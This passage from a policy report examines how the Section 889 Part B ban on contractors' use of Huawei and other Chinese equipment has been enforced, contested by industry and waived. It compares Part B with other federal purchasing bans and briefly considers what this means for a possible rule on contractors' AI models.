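The closest comparison is the enforcement of cybersecurity terms. On July 31, 2025, the Justice Department announced its fifth and sixth settlements of the year with contractors over alleged cybersecurity fraud, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors* (2025). One involved Aero Turbine and its investor, the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners. So the department does pursue contractors over what they promise about their own systems. But cybersecurity terms generally protect systems that hold government information, and a violation is more closely connected to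 the contract than a camera in an unrelated warehouse is.

### Part B in bid protests

The clearest example of a firm losing a contract because of Part B comes from a bid protest, a formal challenge to how an agency handled a competition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, decides many of these protests. The protester in GAO's *QED Group LLC d/b/a Q2 Impact* (2024) was a small business in Arlington, Virginia, that had a project in Egypt for the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

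Q2 Impact had applied for a place on OASIS+, a set of standing contracts through which agencies order services. GSA planned to accept every qualified small business that earned at least 36 of 50 points in its field, so Q2 Impact didn't have to outscore other bidders. The company stated in its proposal that it used covered equipment but would not provide any to GSA. When GSA asked for confirmation, the company explained that all the telephone and internet service it could get in Egypt relied on covered equipment. USAID had granted it a waiver for that reason.

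GSA rejected the proposal in July 2024. Q2 Impact argued that the USAID waiver already covered its use of the equipment, so GSA didn't need to issue another. GSA replied that Part B "does not differentiate the use of equipment or services on one contract or another". GAO agreed with GSA. A waiver applies once, to one agency's purchase, and Q2 Impact hadn't asked GSA for one. A request might not have helped, since agency heads' power to grant Part B waivers had ended in August 2022.

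The case shows how far the ban reaches. Q2 Impact used equipment that belonged to Egyptian networks, for work that another part of the US government had commissioned and approved, and that use still blocked a contract for unrelated services in the United States. The company might have been eligible under the June 2026 proposal, which would let contractors use services that connect to other companies' networks.

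Q2 Impact also complained of unequal treatment. It argued that other companies that had won places on OASIS+ worked in the same region and must have used the same sort of networks, so GSA had either ignored their disclosures or failed to investigate false answers. GAO dismissed this as speculation. GSA said it had compared each company's proposal with its SAM.gov profile and asked about any mismatch. It found one at another bidder, which then clarified that it did not use covered equipment. This check would not catch a company that gave the same wrong answer in both places.

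GAO took a similar view of an agency's duties in a dispute over personal computers for the Department of Veterans Affairs. V3Gate, a losing vendor, argued that the department should have investigated the winner's offer of Lenovo machines because Lenovo had well-known connections to the Chinese government. Lenovo isn't one of the five companies that Section 889 names, and the complaint was about what the government would receive, which Part A covers. According to the contracting news service PubKGroup, GAO rejected the complaint because an agency may rely on a vendor's representation unless it has information to the contrary. Morrison Foerster's *March 2023 Bid Protest Roundup* (2023) gives a similar account of GAO's conclusion in the matter of Sierra7, that the contracting officer did not have to investigate whether the devices fell under the ban before placing the order.

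Bid protests involving Section 889 seem to be uncommon. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023) called a protest over Veterans Affairs computers one of the few to involve the law.

Agencies are stricter about missing answers. One agency removed five of eight proposals from a competition because they didn't follow the instructions. One of the five was from Futron, which had left the yearly Section 889 representation blank, according to GAO. In an earlier case about a GSA order for computer support, MicroTechnologies argued that the Part A representation it had left out was not a material requirement. GAO disagreed, PubKGroup reported.

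These decisions give bidders awkward incentives. A company can lose a contract by leaving the question blank or by truthfully answering "does". If it answers "does not", the agency will normally accept its word. Competitors have a motive to expose a false answer, but they can rarely see what equipment a rival uses, and GAO won't act on a guess.

An AI rule that relied on declarations would have the same weakness for anything that happens inside a lab, such as how well it guards its model weights. The behavior of a commercial model would be easier to verify, because agency staff or a competitor could buy access and test it.

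### Whether contractors still use the equipment

Part B is meant to remove certain equipment from contractors' businesses, but there is little public evidence of how far it has done so, partly because there is no good baseline. The FAR Council described the data on how much covered equipment was in use in 2020 as "extremely limited". The later paperwork notices give the number of forms that agencies expect, but not how many firms report using covered equipment or how many routers or cameras those firms have removed. An audit of a sample of contractors could supply this information, whereas protest decisions mostly record what bidders declared.

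The agencies evidently expect far fewer repeated discoveries of covered equipment than they once did. In 2020 they predicted that 5,140 contractors a year would discover such equipment after an award and file about five reports each, which alone would have produced over 20,000 more responses than respondents. In the May 2026 notice, the difference is only 2,228 across all the forms for Part A and Part B. Contractors may have little covered equipment left, or they may seldom look for it once they have the contract, since the rule doesn't require an audit.

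Many contractors with a few Hikvision cameras or Huawei routers probably replaced them, because the equipment is usually cheap compared with a federal contract. But other American restrictions on Huawei and ZTE in the same years also gave companies reasons to switch, so even a measured decline in use of the equipment would not be due to Part B alone. The ban has the least influence where a contractor depends on someone else's network. GSA's refusal kept Q2 Impact out of OASIS+, but it gave the Egyptian carriers no evident reason to replace their equipment.

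## Why did industry resist Part B, and who was excused from it?

In 2019 and 2020 the White House budget office, the Pentagon's head of purchasing and more than 20 trade associations asked Congress to postpone Part B. Nearly all of them supported its aim, but they objected that the ban was unclear, that it covered equipment far from any federal work, and that contractors could not comply in time. Congress kept the date, but the Director of National Intelligence then excused the Defense Department's purchases of low-risk goods until September 2022 and some foreign aid work until 2028.

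### The campaign for a later date

The first request for a delay came from the Trump administration itself. On June 4, 2019, Russell Vought, acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), warned Vice President Mike Pence and congressional leaders of "a dramatic reduction" in the number of firms that could legally work for the government, Nextgov's *OMB Chief* (2019) reported. OMB sent Congress draft legislation to delay both Part B and a related restriction on recipients of federal grants and loans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Administration Seeks Delay in Extending Government Procurement Ban on Certain Chinese Telecommunications* (2019). It wanted to push back the start of Part B by two years, to August 13, 2022. Fox Business' *Trump budget official pushes for delay in Huawei ban* quotes Vought's argument that the extra preparation would make the ban more effective "without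 compromising desired security objectives".

The FAR Council heard from industry on July 19, 2019. Speakers disagreed about how much harm the ban would do, but all found its wording ambiguous, according to Nextgov's *Industry Wants to Know Exactly What Huawei Ban Means for Contractors* (2019). Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association wanted the regulation to tie the ban to the direct performance of federal contracts. He estimated that 20 percent of small and medium-sized businesses used products from one of the video surveillance companies named in the law. Thomas Goldberg of Honeycomb Secure Systems saw no hardship. He said his company's components cost at least twice as much as others, but its complete system cost the government half as much. Neither speaker was neutral, since Parker represented the security equipment industry and Goldberg's firm sold alternatives to the banned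 products.

Some of the testimony was about Huawei in general. Debra Aron of the consulting firm Charles River Associates estimated that building 5G mobile networks without Huawei could cost the United States between $104 billion and $241 billion in lost output. The estimate is weak evidence about Part B, which applies only to federal contractors.

GSA and NASA held their own events over the following winter, and the Defense Department held a public meeting on March 2, 2020. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Contractors* (2020), defense officials agreed that the text was as broad as industry feared but said they would need strong data and real examples before making meaningful changes in the regulation. The government had not yet published a draft, so contractors had to show the cost of compliance before they knew the requirements.

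The pandemic gave the associations a new argument for delay. On March 31 NDIA and the Professional Services Council, which represents service contractors, asked Congress for six more months so that everyone could concentrate on COVID-19 (Professional Services Council, *PSC and NDIA Seek Extension to NDAA Section 889 Deadline*, 2020). Two weeks later ten associations asked for a full year. In their letter (available from the Security Industry Association, 2020), they predicted that many businesses would have to stop supplying agencies, even with equipment for fighting the coronavirus.

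Senators Marco Rubio and Benjamin Cardin, the leaders of the Senate's small business committee, took a milder position in a May 4 letter to Vought (Office of Senator Rubio, 2020). They called the ban "a vital step" and asked for a clear path to compliance and a reasonable time frame for small firms.

The Pentagon also asked for a delay. On June 10, Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, told the House Armed Services Committee that her department was "100 percent behind the intent" of Part B but that contractors needed more time. She worried that "one camera in a parking lot" belonging to somebody "six or seven levels down in the supply chain" would disqualify a major defense contractor. The committee's transcript, *Department of Defense COVID-19 Response to Defense Industrial Base Challenges* (2021), shows that she was answering Representative Vicky Hartzler,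 a strong supporter of the ban who had offered an amendment to extend it to Hikvision, Hytera and Dahua. Lord suggested about one more year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Industry & DoD Push for Delay in Implementing the Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020).

Several members of Congress tried to delay Part B through the next defense bill. Senator Ron Johnson proposed moving the start date to August 13, 2021, and 22 associations supported him in a July 1 letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020). Representative Virginia Foxx proposed January 1, 2022. Hartzler added an amendment to the House bill, but it only drew attention to the dangers of a hurried start. On July 15, a slightly larger group of associations asked Congress to include a delay in the next pandemic relief law instead, in another letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020). None of these attempts changed the date.

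An early version of the rule came out on July 10 and the official text on July 14, 30 days before Part B took effect. Because it was an interim rule, it became binding before the government had considered public comments, which were due a month after that date. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) complained that business groups had pressed for many months for an ordinary proposed rule.

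The associations' complaint about timing was fair but overstated. Congress had passed the ban in 2018 with two years' notice, and the names of the five companies were public from the start. A firm could have started replacing Huawei routers without waiting for the regulation. But until the last month before the ban took effect, it couldn't have known how hard it had to search or whether its affiliates' equipment would count.

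### The objections and the replies

The associations complained most often that the law doesn't define "use". At the March 2020 meeting, they asked whether a company that sold banned products to private customers would be using them (Blank Rome, *Five Steps to Take to Prepare for Part B of the Section*, 2020). Johnson's amendment would have narrowed the term and delayed the ban (JD Supra, 2020). Defense officials were open to changes if industry supplied strong data, but the interim rule still didn't define "use". Industry was right to object, and the FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would settle some of the questions contractors had been asking for six years.

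Industry did better on the definition of "entity". Some lawyers had expected the ban to cover a contractor's affiliates, but the July 2020 rule left them out, which the Chamber called "constructive". This exclusion was probably more valuable to a large corporate group than a year's delay, because the Council never added affiliates later.

Contractors also said they couldn't see inside their suppliers' systems. Kea Matory of NDIA said in Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* that banned devices "don't necessarily have Huawei, ZTE stamped on the side". The ten associations had warned in their April letter that the ban would apply even to a provider that didn't know about the equipment.

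The interim rule answered most of this objection by requiring firms to search only their own information and applying the ban only to prime contractors. The camera in Lord's example would not disqualify a major contractor unless the contractor itself used it. The associations raised a similar objection in November 2022, when Congress considered extending Section 889 to Chinese semiconductors. In a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), they explained that many smaller firms buy finished modules whose makers use chips from several sources. The chips inside a router are harder for a buyer to trace than the router itself, which has a label.

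Foreign offices posed a different problem, because a company might know exactly whose equipment it depended on and have no alternative. This was a real problem in many countries, though one association overstated it in March 2020 by claiming that the ban would exclude contractors with virtually any presence overseas. According to InterAction, an alliance of aid groups, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) estimated that nearly 70 percent of its own missions relied on communications providers with prohibited technology. Its examples were Egypt, Indonesia and Uganda.

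The FAR Council justified the ban by arguing that Chinese companies must by law cooperate with their country's intelligence services, which might control the equipment "in both peacetime and crisis". A foreign network built by Huawei fits that concern, but refusing a contract to an aid group in Cairo does not change the network, and the USAID mission in the same city depends on the same kind of provider. Later events supported this objection more clearly than any other, because the government repeatedly made exceptions for such cases.

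Finally, critics objected that Part B would do little for security where the equipment was far from federal data. James Gauch, a lawyer at Jones Day, told the FAR Council in 2019 that supply chain risk was not limited to a few vendors and that excluding companies by national origin "will not address those risks". He wanted the government to assess risk case by case. Nextgov's *Pentagon Acquisition Chief Hints Section 889 Supply Chain Waiver May Be Extended* quotes Lord's reply that Chinese technology in telecommunications systems had "proven to be a problem in terms of exfiltration of data". That is a reason to keep the equipment away from sensitive data, but it doesn't show that every such device in a contractor's business is dangerous. By the time Lord made the remark, her department had already obtained an exception for suppliers of low-risk goods.

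### How the two waivers work

Section 889 provides two ways to excuse a contractor from Part B. The head of an agency could grant a waiver for a particular case, but only until August 13, 2022. The Director of National Intelligence can still grant one, with no end date.

Under the July 2020 rule in the Federal Register, an agency head's waiver involved these steps:

1. The bidder disclosed in its offer that it used covered equipment in a way that Part B forbids. The offer itself then counted as a request for a waiver.
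2. The contracting officer decided whether the agency needed a waiver to make the award. If so, the officer asked the bidder for a "compelling justification" for more time, a full account of the covered equipment in its supply chain and a plan for phasing it out. The account listed categories of equipment and the kinds of system that contained them.
3. The agency consulted the intelligence director's office and confirmed that the office had no information suggesting a material increase in risk to national security. The agency also needed a senior official for supply chain risk and a role in sharing information with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body that coordinates agencies' work on such risks.
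4. The agency gave the intelligence director's office and the Security Council 15 days' notice that it intended to grant the waiver.
5. Within 30 days of granting it, the agency sent Congress the account of the equipment, the phase-out plan and a statement that, to its knowledge, the waiver did not materially increase the risk.

In an emergency, an agency head could skip the consultation and advance notice and instead give notice within 30 days of the award. A contractor with a waiver still had to report any further covered equipment it discovered.

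This waiver only gave a contractor more time to comply. It suited a company halfway through replacing its cameras, but was much less suitable for one working in a country where every network used Huawei equipment. That company could hardly write a credible phase-out plan unless it meant to leave the country.

The intelligence director can grant a waiver under a simpler test, by determining that it is "in the national security interests of the United States". The statute requires no phase-out plan, and in practice directors have granted waivers for whole classes of purchases, which spares agencies from handling thousands of separate requests.

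Nobody seems to have published how many waivers agency heads granted, though someone could count them from the notice to Congress that each one required. Without that count, there is no way to tell whether the detailed procedure discouraged applicants or whether agencies excused many firms in the first two years.

### The Pentagon's low-risk goods

The Defense Department got its first waiver on August 12, 2020, the day before Part B took effect. John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, granted it at Lord's request. The waiver lasted until September 30 and covered food, clothing, maintenance services, non-electronic construction materials and other goods that Ratcliffe's office considered low-risk. It excluded major weapons systems and any work supporting them. Lord said the department needed the waiver to finish its purchases for the fiscal year before the money expired.

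Ratcliffe wanted more information before he would consider an extension, according to Venable's *Section 889 Update* (2020). The department had to show that it understood the added risks, describe what it was doing about them, and commit to a plan for finding suppliers that didn't use the equipment.

The waiver caused some confusion because companies were already receiving contract changes that imposed Part B when they learned from a news article that the ban might not apply to them. Matory said NDIA's members were sending her the article and asking what it meant.

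On September 29 Ratcliffe extended the waiver for two years without changing its other terms, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2020). A Pentagon spokeswoman told Inside Defense (2020) that the waiver was for "low-risk, high-volume items" and that the department wasn't seeking other waivers. The department had defined the exempt goods by the government's product codes, but PilieroMazza found no public guidance on which products counted as low-risk. The firm advised contractors to check whether their contracts still contained the Section 889 clauses.

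The extended waiver ended on September 30, 2022, seven weeks after the date to which OMB had asked in 2019 to delay all of Part B. Suppliers of food and clothing to the armed forces therefore got roughly the delay that Congress had refused to give everyone. Blank Rome's *DoD Section 889 Telecommunications Prohibition Waiver Expires* (2022) explains that from October 1 all defense contractors had to comply and the department's head could no longer grant waivers. Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022) gave the example of a contractor that would now be ineligible because its office in Thailand had Huawei equipment, even if it complied everywhere else. There is no public sign that the department obtained a replacement waiver.

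This waiver weakened the ban for two years in a large but relatively safe part of military purchasing. It was also a crude measure of risk, because it depended on what contractors sold, not on the equipment they used. A clothing company could keep its contract even if its whole head office ran on Huawei switches, while an engineering firm could lose its contract because of a single isolated router.

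By September 2020, Lord was more optimistic, saying she was "very, very pleased" with industry's progress and that waivers would be "by exception". Her earlier plea for delay is still relevant to a similar AI rule. The Pentagon supported the ban but asked for relief because it depended on its suppliers, and it has fewer alternative sources of advanced AI models than of food and clothing.

### Foreign aid and the waiver to 2028

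USAID also had a waiver from 2020, for phone and internet services. USAID (2020) told its partners in a notice that this waiver, too, would run until September 30, 2022. It issued the notice within a day of PilieroMazza's advice that no agency except the Defense Department had a waiver. Contractors still had to disclose the equipment they used, and USAID then decided whether the waiver covered all of it. USAID told them to phase out the equipment if they wanted to keep working for USAID after 2022.

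Many could not, because the local networks had not changed. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, USAID told its partners in 2021 that it had a modified waiver from the intelligence director, valid through 2028, for countries with no compliant telecommunications provider. Smith, who handled government affairs at Humentum, an association for aid organizations, wrote that the State Department sought a six-year extension of its own waiver.

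Agencies needed waivers from the intelligence director even more for grants than for contracts. Section 889 restricts how recipients spend grant money, but Devex reported that agency heads could not waive that restriction case by case. Agencies had to ask the director for a limited blanket waiver and pass it on to the organizations they funded.

The 2028 waiver made Part B workable in places where strict compliance would have meant ending the aid program. It did little to weaken the ban's influence over equipment, since a contractor that can't choose its network can't put much pressure on the company that runs it. But the security risk remained, and a seven-year waiver is closer to a permanent exception than to the short transition Congress allowed agency heads to grant.

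The intelligence director's waiver may also have effects beyond foreign aid. GSA excluded Q2 Impact from its OASIS+ contracts because of the company's telephone and internet service in Egypt, and the company sued after GAO rejected its protest. The Court of Federal Claims sided with the company and rejected the government's position that the waiver did not apply, according to PubK's *The Agency Said the Protester's Waiver for Covered Telecommunications Equipment Wasn't Valid*. The decision gives a contractor that one agency needs abroad a better argument that it should remain eligible for work from other agencies at home.

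## Which other purchasing laws reach the whole firm, and which stop at the contract?

Most federal purchasing bans apply only to the contract, and Part B is one of the few that reach the contractor's whole business. Most of the new bans on foreign technology that Congress has passed since 2018 are also limited to the contract, but a law it passed in 2024 on contractors' lobbyists reaches further than Part B in some respects.

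| Law | What triggers ineligibility | Reach | Affiliates | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part B | Using covered equipment | What the firm uses anywhere | Not covered | Director of National Intelligence |
| Sudan certification | Oil, power, mining or arms business in Sudan | Whom the firm deals with | Not covered | President |
| Iran certification | Sanctionable activities, or dealings with the Revolutionary Guard | Whom the firm deals with | Companies the bidder owns or controls | President |
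| Disability and veterans' employment laws | Serious breach of hiring duties | The firm's whole workforce | Covered if they operate as a single employer | Labor Department, for separate facilities |
| Lobbyist ban (10 U.S.C. 4663) | Sharing a lobbyist with a listed Chinese military company | Whom the firm deals with | Parents and subsidiaries | Secretary of Defense |
| TikTok clause | Having the app on devices used for the contract | What the firm uses to perform the contract | Not covered | Agency, in limited cases |
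| Supply chain security orders | Providing or using an excluded product or source | What the firm sells, or uses to perform the contract | Not covered | Official who issued the order |
| BIOSECURE provisions | Providing or using biotechnology from a company of concern | What the firm sells, or uses to perform the contract | Not covered | Agency head, with White House budget office approval |
| Semiconductor ban (Section 5949) | Selling electronics that contain certain Chinese chips | What the firm sells | Not covered | Agency heads |
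| Section 889 rule for grants | Spending award money on covered equipment | What the award pays for | Not covered | Director of National Intelligence |

### Older rules that reach the whole firm

The Sudan certification comes from the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007. A bidder certifies that it does no business in Sudan in power production, mining, oil or military equipment, apart from exempt activities such as supplying humanitarian groups. This applies whatever the bidder is offering to sell. An engineering company that services a Sudanese oil field can't win a federal contract to repair a bridge in Ohio, even if it would use different staff and machinery.

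Under the Iran certification, a bidder certifies that neither it nor any company it owns or controls engages in activities that could bring sanctions under the Iran Sanctions Act, such as large investments in Iranian oil, or knowingly does business above a small threshold with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A company therefore can't stay eligible by moving its Iranian business into a subsidiary, whereas under Part B it could do so with an office that uses Huawei routers.

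These certifications cover much of a firm's business but require little searching. Managers usually know whether their company works in a Sudanese oil field, but they are much less likely to know who made the switches that carry their Jakarta office's telephone calls.

Employment rules for contractors also cover the whole company, though a firm accepts them with the contract rather than having to meet them before it can bid. The best known was Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, which forbade contractors to discriminate and required many of them to take affirmative action throughout their workforce. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same order told agencies to have contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law, and that certification also covers the whole company.

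The revocation left in place two statutes, one for people with disabilities and one for certain veterans. Congress originally limited the disability law, Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, to the hiring of people "to carry out such contract". It removed those words in 1992, so the duty now covers employees who never do federal work. In exchange, Congress let the Labor Department exempt a facility that is entirely separate from the contractor's government work.

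Part B has no such exemption. If it did, a firm could keep Hikvision cameras in a warehouse by showing that the site was unrelated to its federal contracts, and the ban would lose most of its influence over private business.

### The ban on shared lobbyists

The newest ban that reaches a whole firm applies only to defense contracts. Since June 30, 2026, section 4663 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code has barred the Defense Department from contracting with a firm if the firm, its parent or one of its subsidiaries has a contract with a "covered lobbyist". A covered lobbyist is one that also lobbies for a company on the 1260H list, the department's register of Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

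For example, an aircraft maker would be ineligible for defense contracts if it hired a Washington firm to lobby on airport taxes while another team at that firm lobbied on customs rules for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. According to Wiley Rein's alert *Contractors Should Prepare for Looming Prohibition on Contracting with Lobbyists* (2026), contractors have to ask about such connections even when the lobbying is unrelated to their own operations.

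The lobbyist ban covers more of a corporate group than Part B does, because a contractor can't avoid it by moving the lobbying contract to its parent company. It is also more lenient about mistakes, since the statute itself exempts a contractor that makes reasonable inquiries and concludes that a firm isn't a covered lobbyist, whereas the similar protection under Part B comes from the FAR. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban by notifying Congress, without meeting any stated test.

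Contractors were at first unsure how many Chinese companies the ban involved. The law firm Parker Poe's *Defense contractors face new compliance requirements* (2026) warned that the Pentagon's June 29 instructions defined Chinese military companies more broadly than the statute. The revised instructions, *Class Deviation* (2026), still include companies on Treasury and Commerce Department lists in that general definition, but use only the 1260H list to define a covered lobbyist.

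The ban quickly affected people who had no contract with the Defense Department. Lobbying firms had to choose between the listed Chinese companies and American defense contractors, and they dropped the Chinese companies. All of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew their registrations within a few weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). Alibaba argued that no established lobbying firm would give up access to tens of thousands of Pentagon contractors to represent it.

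The speed of the lobbyists' response is only modest evidence of how well a ban on contractors using non-compliant AI models would work, because a contractor can replace a lobbyist more easily than software its staff use every day.

The Defense Department had added Alibaba to the list on June 8. Alibaba sued on June 23 and, on the day the ban took effect, asked the court to suspend it. On July 5, 2026, Judge Eumi K. Lee of the federal court for the Northern District of California ordered the department not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company when applying the lobbyist ban. The order was to last until she decided Alibaba's request or 60 days after a hearing, whichever came first.

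Both sides agreed to the July order, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, so it didn't decide whether the ban was lawful. The department maintained that the ban was constitutional and told contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

Lee held the hearing on August 27 and granted a preliminary injunction on October 26. It bars the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they, their parents or their subsidiaries do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba remains on the list while its case continues. The injunction covers only lobbying for Alibaba, so the ban still applies to a contractor that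 shares a lobbyist with another listed company. Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD filed a similar suit in September, arguing that the ban violates their freedom of speech.

The department's other restrictions on listed companies apply to its own purchases. It may not award a contract to a listed company or to a firm that one controls, and from 2027 it may not buy their products or services through third parties. An older law bars it from acquiring military goods from Chinese military companies through a subcontract at any level. A defense contractor can comply with all of these and still use a listed company's products in its own offices.

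### Rules that stop at the contract

A firm can comply with the TikTok clause, which entered federal contracts in June 2023, by keeping separate devices for contract work. The clause bans TikTok and other apps from its Chinese developer, ByteDance, on government devices and on devices that a contractor uses under the contract, including an employee's own phone if it is used for that work. The contractor's marketing team can still run a TikTok account from phones that aren't used for the contract. Unlike Part B, the clause must also be included in subcontracts, so it covers more companies but a smaller part of each company's business.

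Orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act work in much the same way. The act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence exclude a product or supplier that they consider a security risk. A contractor may not then provide the excluded item or use it in performing the contract. Congress passed the act in December 2018, four months after Part B, but gave it this narrower reach.

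In June 2026, the FAR Council proposed a single standard of inquiry. Under it, a bidder would still look for Huawei equipment throughout its business, but for TikTok only on devices it planned to use for the contract. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes a separate proposed rule that would let individual agencies exclude suppliers from their own purchases. That power is related to the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic in 2026.

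The BIOSECURE provisions, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, come closest to Part B in their wording. An agency may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". It also may not contract with an entity that uses such equipment or services, but unlike Part B, this ban covers only use that occurs in performing the contract with the agency.

Suppose a drug company sells a vaccine to the Department of Veterans Affairs and hires a Chinese laboratory, which the government has listed as a company of concern, to develop a cancer drug for private patients. The company can keep the vaccine contract as long as the laboratory's work plays no part in it. Without the added words, the company would have to drop the laboratory to keep the contract.

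The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program shares one of Part B's purposes, protecting government data on contractors' own systems, but it covers only information systems that a contractor uses to perform the contract and that handle certain government information. In July 2026 the department suspended the program's next phase and told contracting officers to remove or revise its requirements, although it still allows contractors to assess themselves.

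### The same equipment under a grant

Section 889 has a narrower rule for organizations that receive federal grants and loans. Congress barred agencies from spending grant or loan money on covered equipment, but it did not bar them from funding organizations that use it. OMB, which writes the common rules for grants, set out this restriction in section 200.216 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

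OMB's wording was confusing at first. An early version from 2020 barred recipients from using government funds to contract with "entities that use covered technology", which closely resembled Part B. In October 2023 OMB proposed wording that let recipients use covered equipment "for their own purposes (not program activities)" if they hadn't bought it with federal funds. Commenters thought this implied a ban on using the equipment in the funded program.

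OMB deleted the sentence in its final guidance of April 2024. According to the National Law Review, OMB explained that an organization that uses covered equipment may receive a grant, but the grant "must not pay for" the equipment. A recipient may therefore use the equipment even in work the grant supports, if it pays for the equipment with other money.

A university that bought Huawei routers for its campus network with tuition fees can receive a federal grant to study crop diseases and send its research data through those routers. If it bids for a federal contract to do the same study, Part B makes it ineligible unless it obtains a waiver. The security risk is the same in both cases because the routers, data and researchers are the same.

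The grants rule does impose some limits. The university can't count the routers toward any share of the project's cost it has promised to pay, and it has to leave their cost out of the overhead it charges to federal awards. It also can't pay for covered equipment with income from the funded project. But it doesn't have to search the campus for covered equipment or sign a separate Section 889 statement, since the certifications that come with any award and with later payment requests are enough.

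This rule also explains why aid groups working under grants still needed waivers in places such as Egypt. A group could legally use a telephone network that relied on Huawei equipment, but without a waiver it couldn't charge the phone bill to the grant. A large university can easily pay such bills from other funds, but a small charity funded almost entirely by federal grants may not be able to, so the narrow rule comes close to banning use for that charity.

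### How the semiconductor ban lost its longer reach

Congress considered a second Part B in 2022, this time for computer chips. That September, Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn proposed a ban, modeled on Section 889, on chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. It would have barred agencies from buying products containing the chips and contractors from using them. An article in Defense One (2022) argued that both restrictions were critical to the ban's effectiveness.

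By December 1 the senators' text no longer banned contractors from using the chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ease proposed curbs on government use of Chinese chips* (2022). The ban became law later that month as Section 5949 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023.

| Version | Chips in what the government buys | Chips in the contractor's own equipment | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, September 2022 | Banned | Banned | At once or after two years |
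| Enacted law, December 2022 | Banned, with an extra ban for critical systems | Allowed | After five years |
| Proposed rule, February 2026 | As enacted, but with most commercial services exempt | Allowed | December 23, 2027 |

The enacted law still has two halves, and the second begins much like Part B. An agency may not "enter into a contract (or extend or renew a contract) with an ...". Part B then describes an entity that uses the banned equipment, while Section 5949 describes a contract to buy electronic products that use other products containing the chips. JD Supra's *FY 2023 NDAA muddies the water* explains that "use" now refers to what the government is buying.

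This second half applies only to critical systems, which are government systems for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground control station for drones. An agency could not buy the station for a critical system if the drone it controlled contained a banned chip, even if the station itself contained none. The first half of the law applies to electronics bought for any federal purpose, so it covers an office printer.

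A consulting firm whose laptops contain YMTC memory chips would have been ineligible under the September proposal. Under the enacted law, it can keep the laptops and sell its advice to any agency, but once the ban takes effect, a company can't sell the same laptops to an agency.

The negotiators made this result less clear in the statement that accompanied the bill. They wrote that federal contractors and their suppliers, including subsidiaries and affiliates, "should not utilize" the three companies, and they expected the FAR Council to cover contractors and suppliers as far as it could. JD Supra warned that such a rule would be more onerous than Part B, which does not cover affiliates.

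The FAR Council followed the law's text instead. Under its February 2026 proposal, bidders would inquire only into the electronics they provide to the government, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Most commercial services, except information technology and telecommunications, would be exempt. One reason the Council gave was that the government may be only a small part of the market for such services. It had a similar worry in 2020 but still applied Part B to commercial services.

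The proposed rule is less strict than Part B in other ways. Contractors could keep using chips in equipment they had acquired before the ban took effect. An agency head could grant a renewable two-year waiver if compliant products were unavailable or prohibitively expensive, whereas agency heads can no longer waive Part B. Prime contractors would, however, have to pass the ban on to subcontractors that supply electronics, because a chip installed by a subcontractor still ends up in the finished product.

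### Has Congress moved away from the Part B design?

Most of Congress's bans on equipment and services stop at the contract. Part B was broader than the ban just before it, a provision in the NDAA for fiscal year 2018 that barred the Defense Department from buying systems for nuclear deterrence or homeland defense that relied on Huawei or ZTE equipment. After Part B followed the next year, Congress limited the supply chain orders, the drone ban of 2023 and the BIOSECURE provisions to what contractors sell or use in federal work. The semiconductor ban is the clearest case, because Congress started with a version of Part B and removed its reach into the rest of the contractor's business.

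The debate over the chip ban gives a partial explanation. Trade groups argued that removing such chips from common appliances, or making contractors pay for it, would not improve national security. Reuters reported that the senators changed the text amid this pushback, and noted that the chips are hard to trace. A JD Supra article said the lobbying "may have been" the reason. In their own statement, the negotiators asked for the opposite of what the text provides, so the statement does not suggest that Congress had lost interest in what contractors use.

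The narrower version may also have been enough for the sponsors' main purpose. *After launching push in upstate NY Schumer announces his legislation to limit*, from Schumer's office, describes the provision as preventing the government from buying and using the chips, and the enacted law still does that.

Difficulty of tracing can't be the whole explanation. A drug company knows which laboratories it hires, so it could easily trace them to comply with a firm-wide BIOSECURE ban, yet Congress limited the ban to federal contracts. The cost of giving up a supplier probably mattered more, because American drug companies depend heavily on Chinese firms for research and manufacturing. The lobbyist ban fits this explanation, since a defense contractor can find out who else its lobbyists represent and can hire different ones at little cost.

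Congress has also left Part B in place without narrowing it to match the later bans, which show that lawmakers knew how to write a narrower rule.

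## How far may the government go in law?

Congress has wide power to decide which companies the government buys from, and a federal court upheld Section 889 when Huawei challenged it. Two limits matter most for a rule that covers a contractor's whole business. The government generally may not use its money to control speech outside the program it funds. And a President who sets a condition without new legislation needs an existing statute that allows it.

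### From choosing suppliers to regulating them

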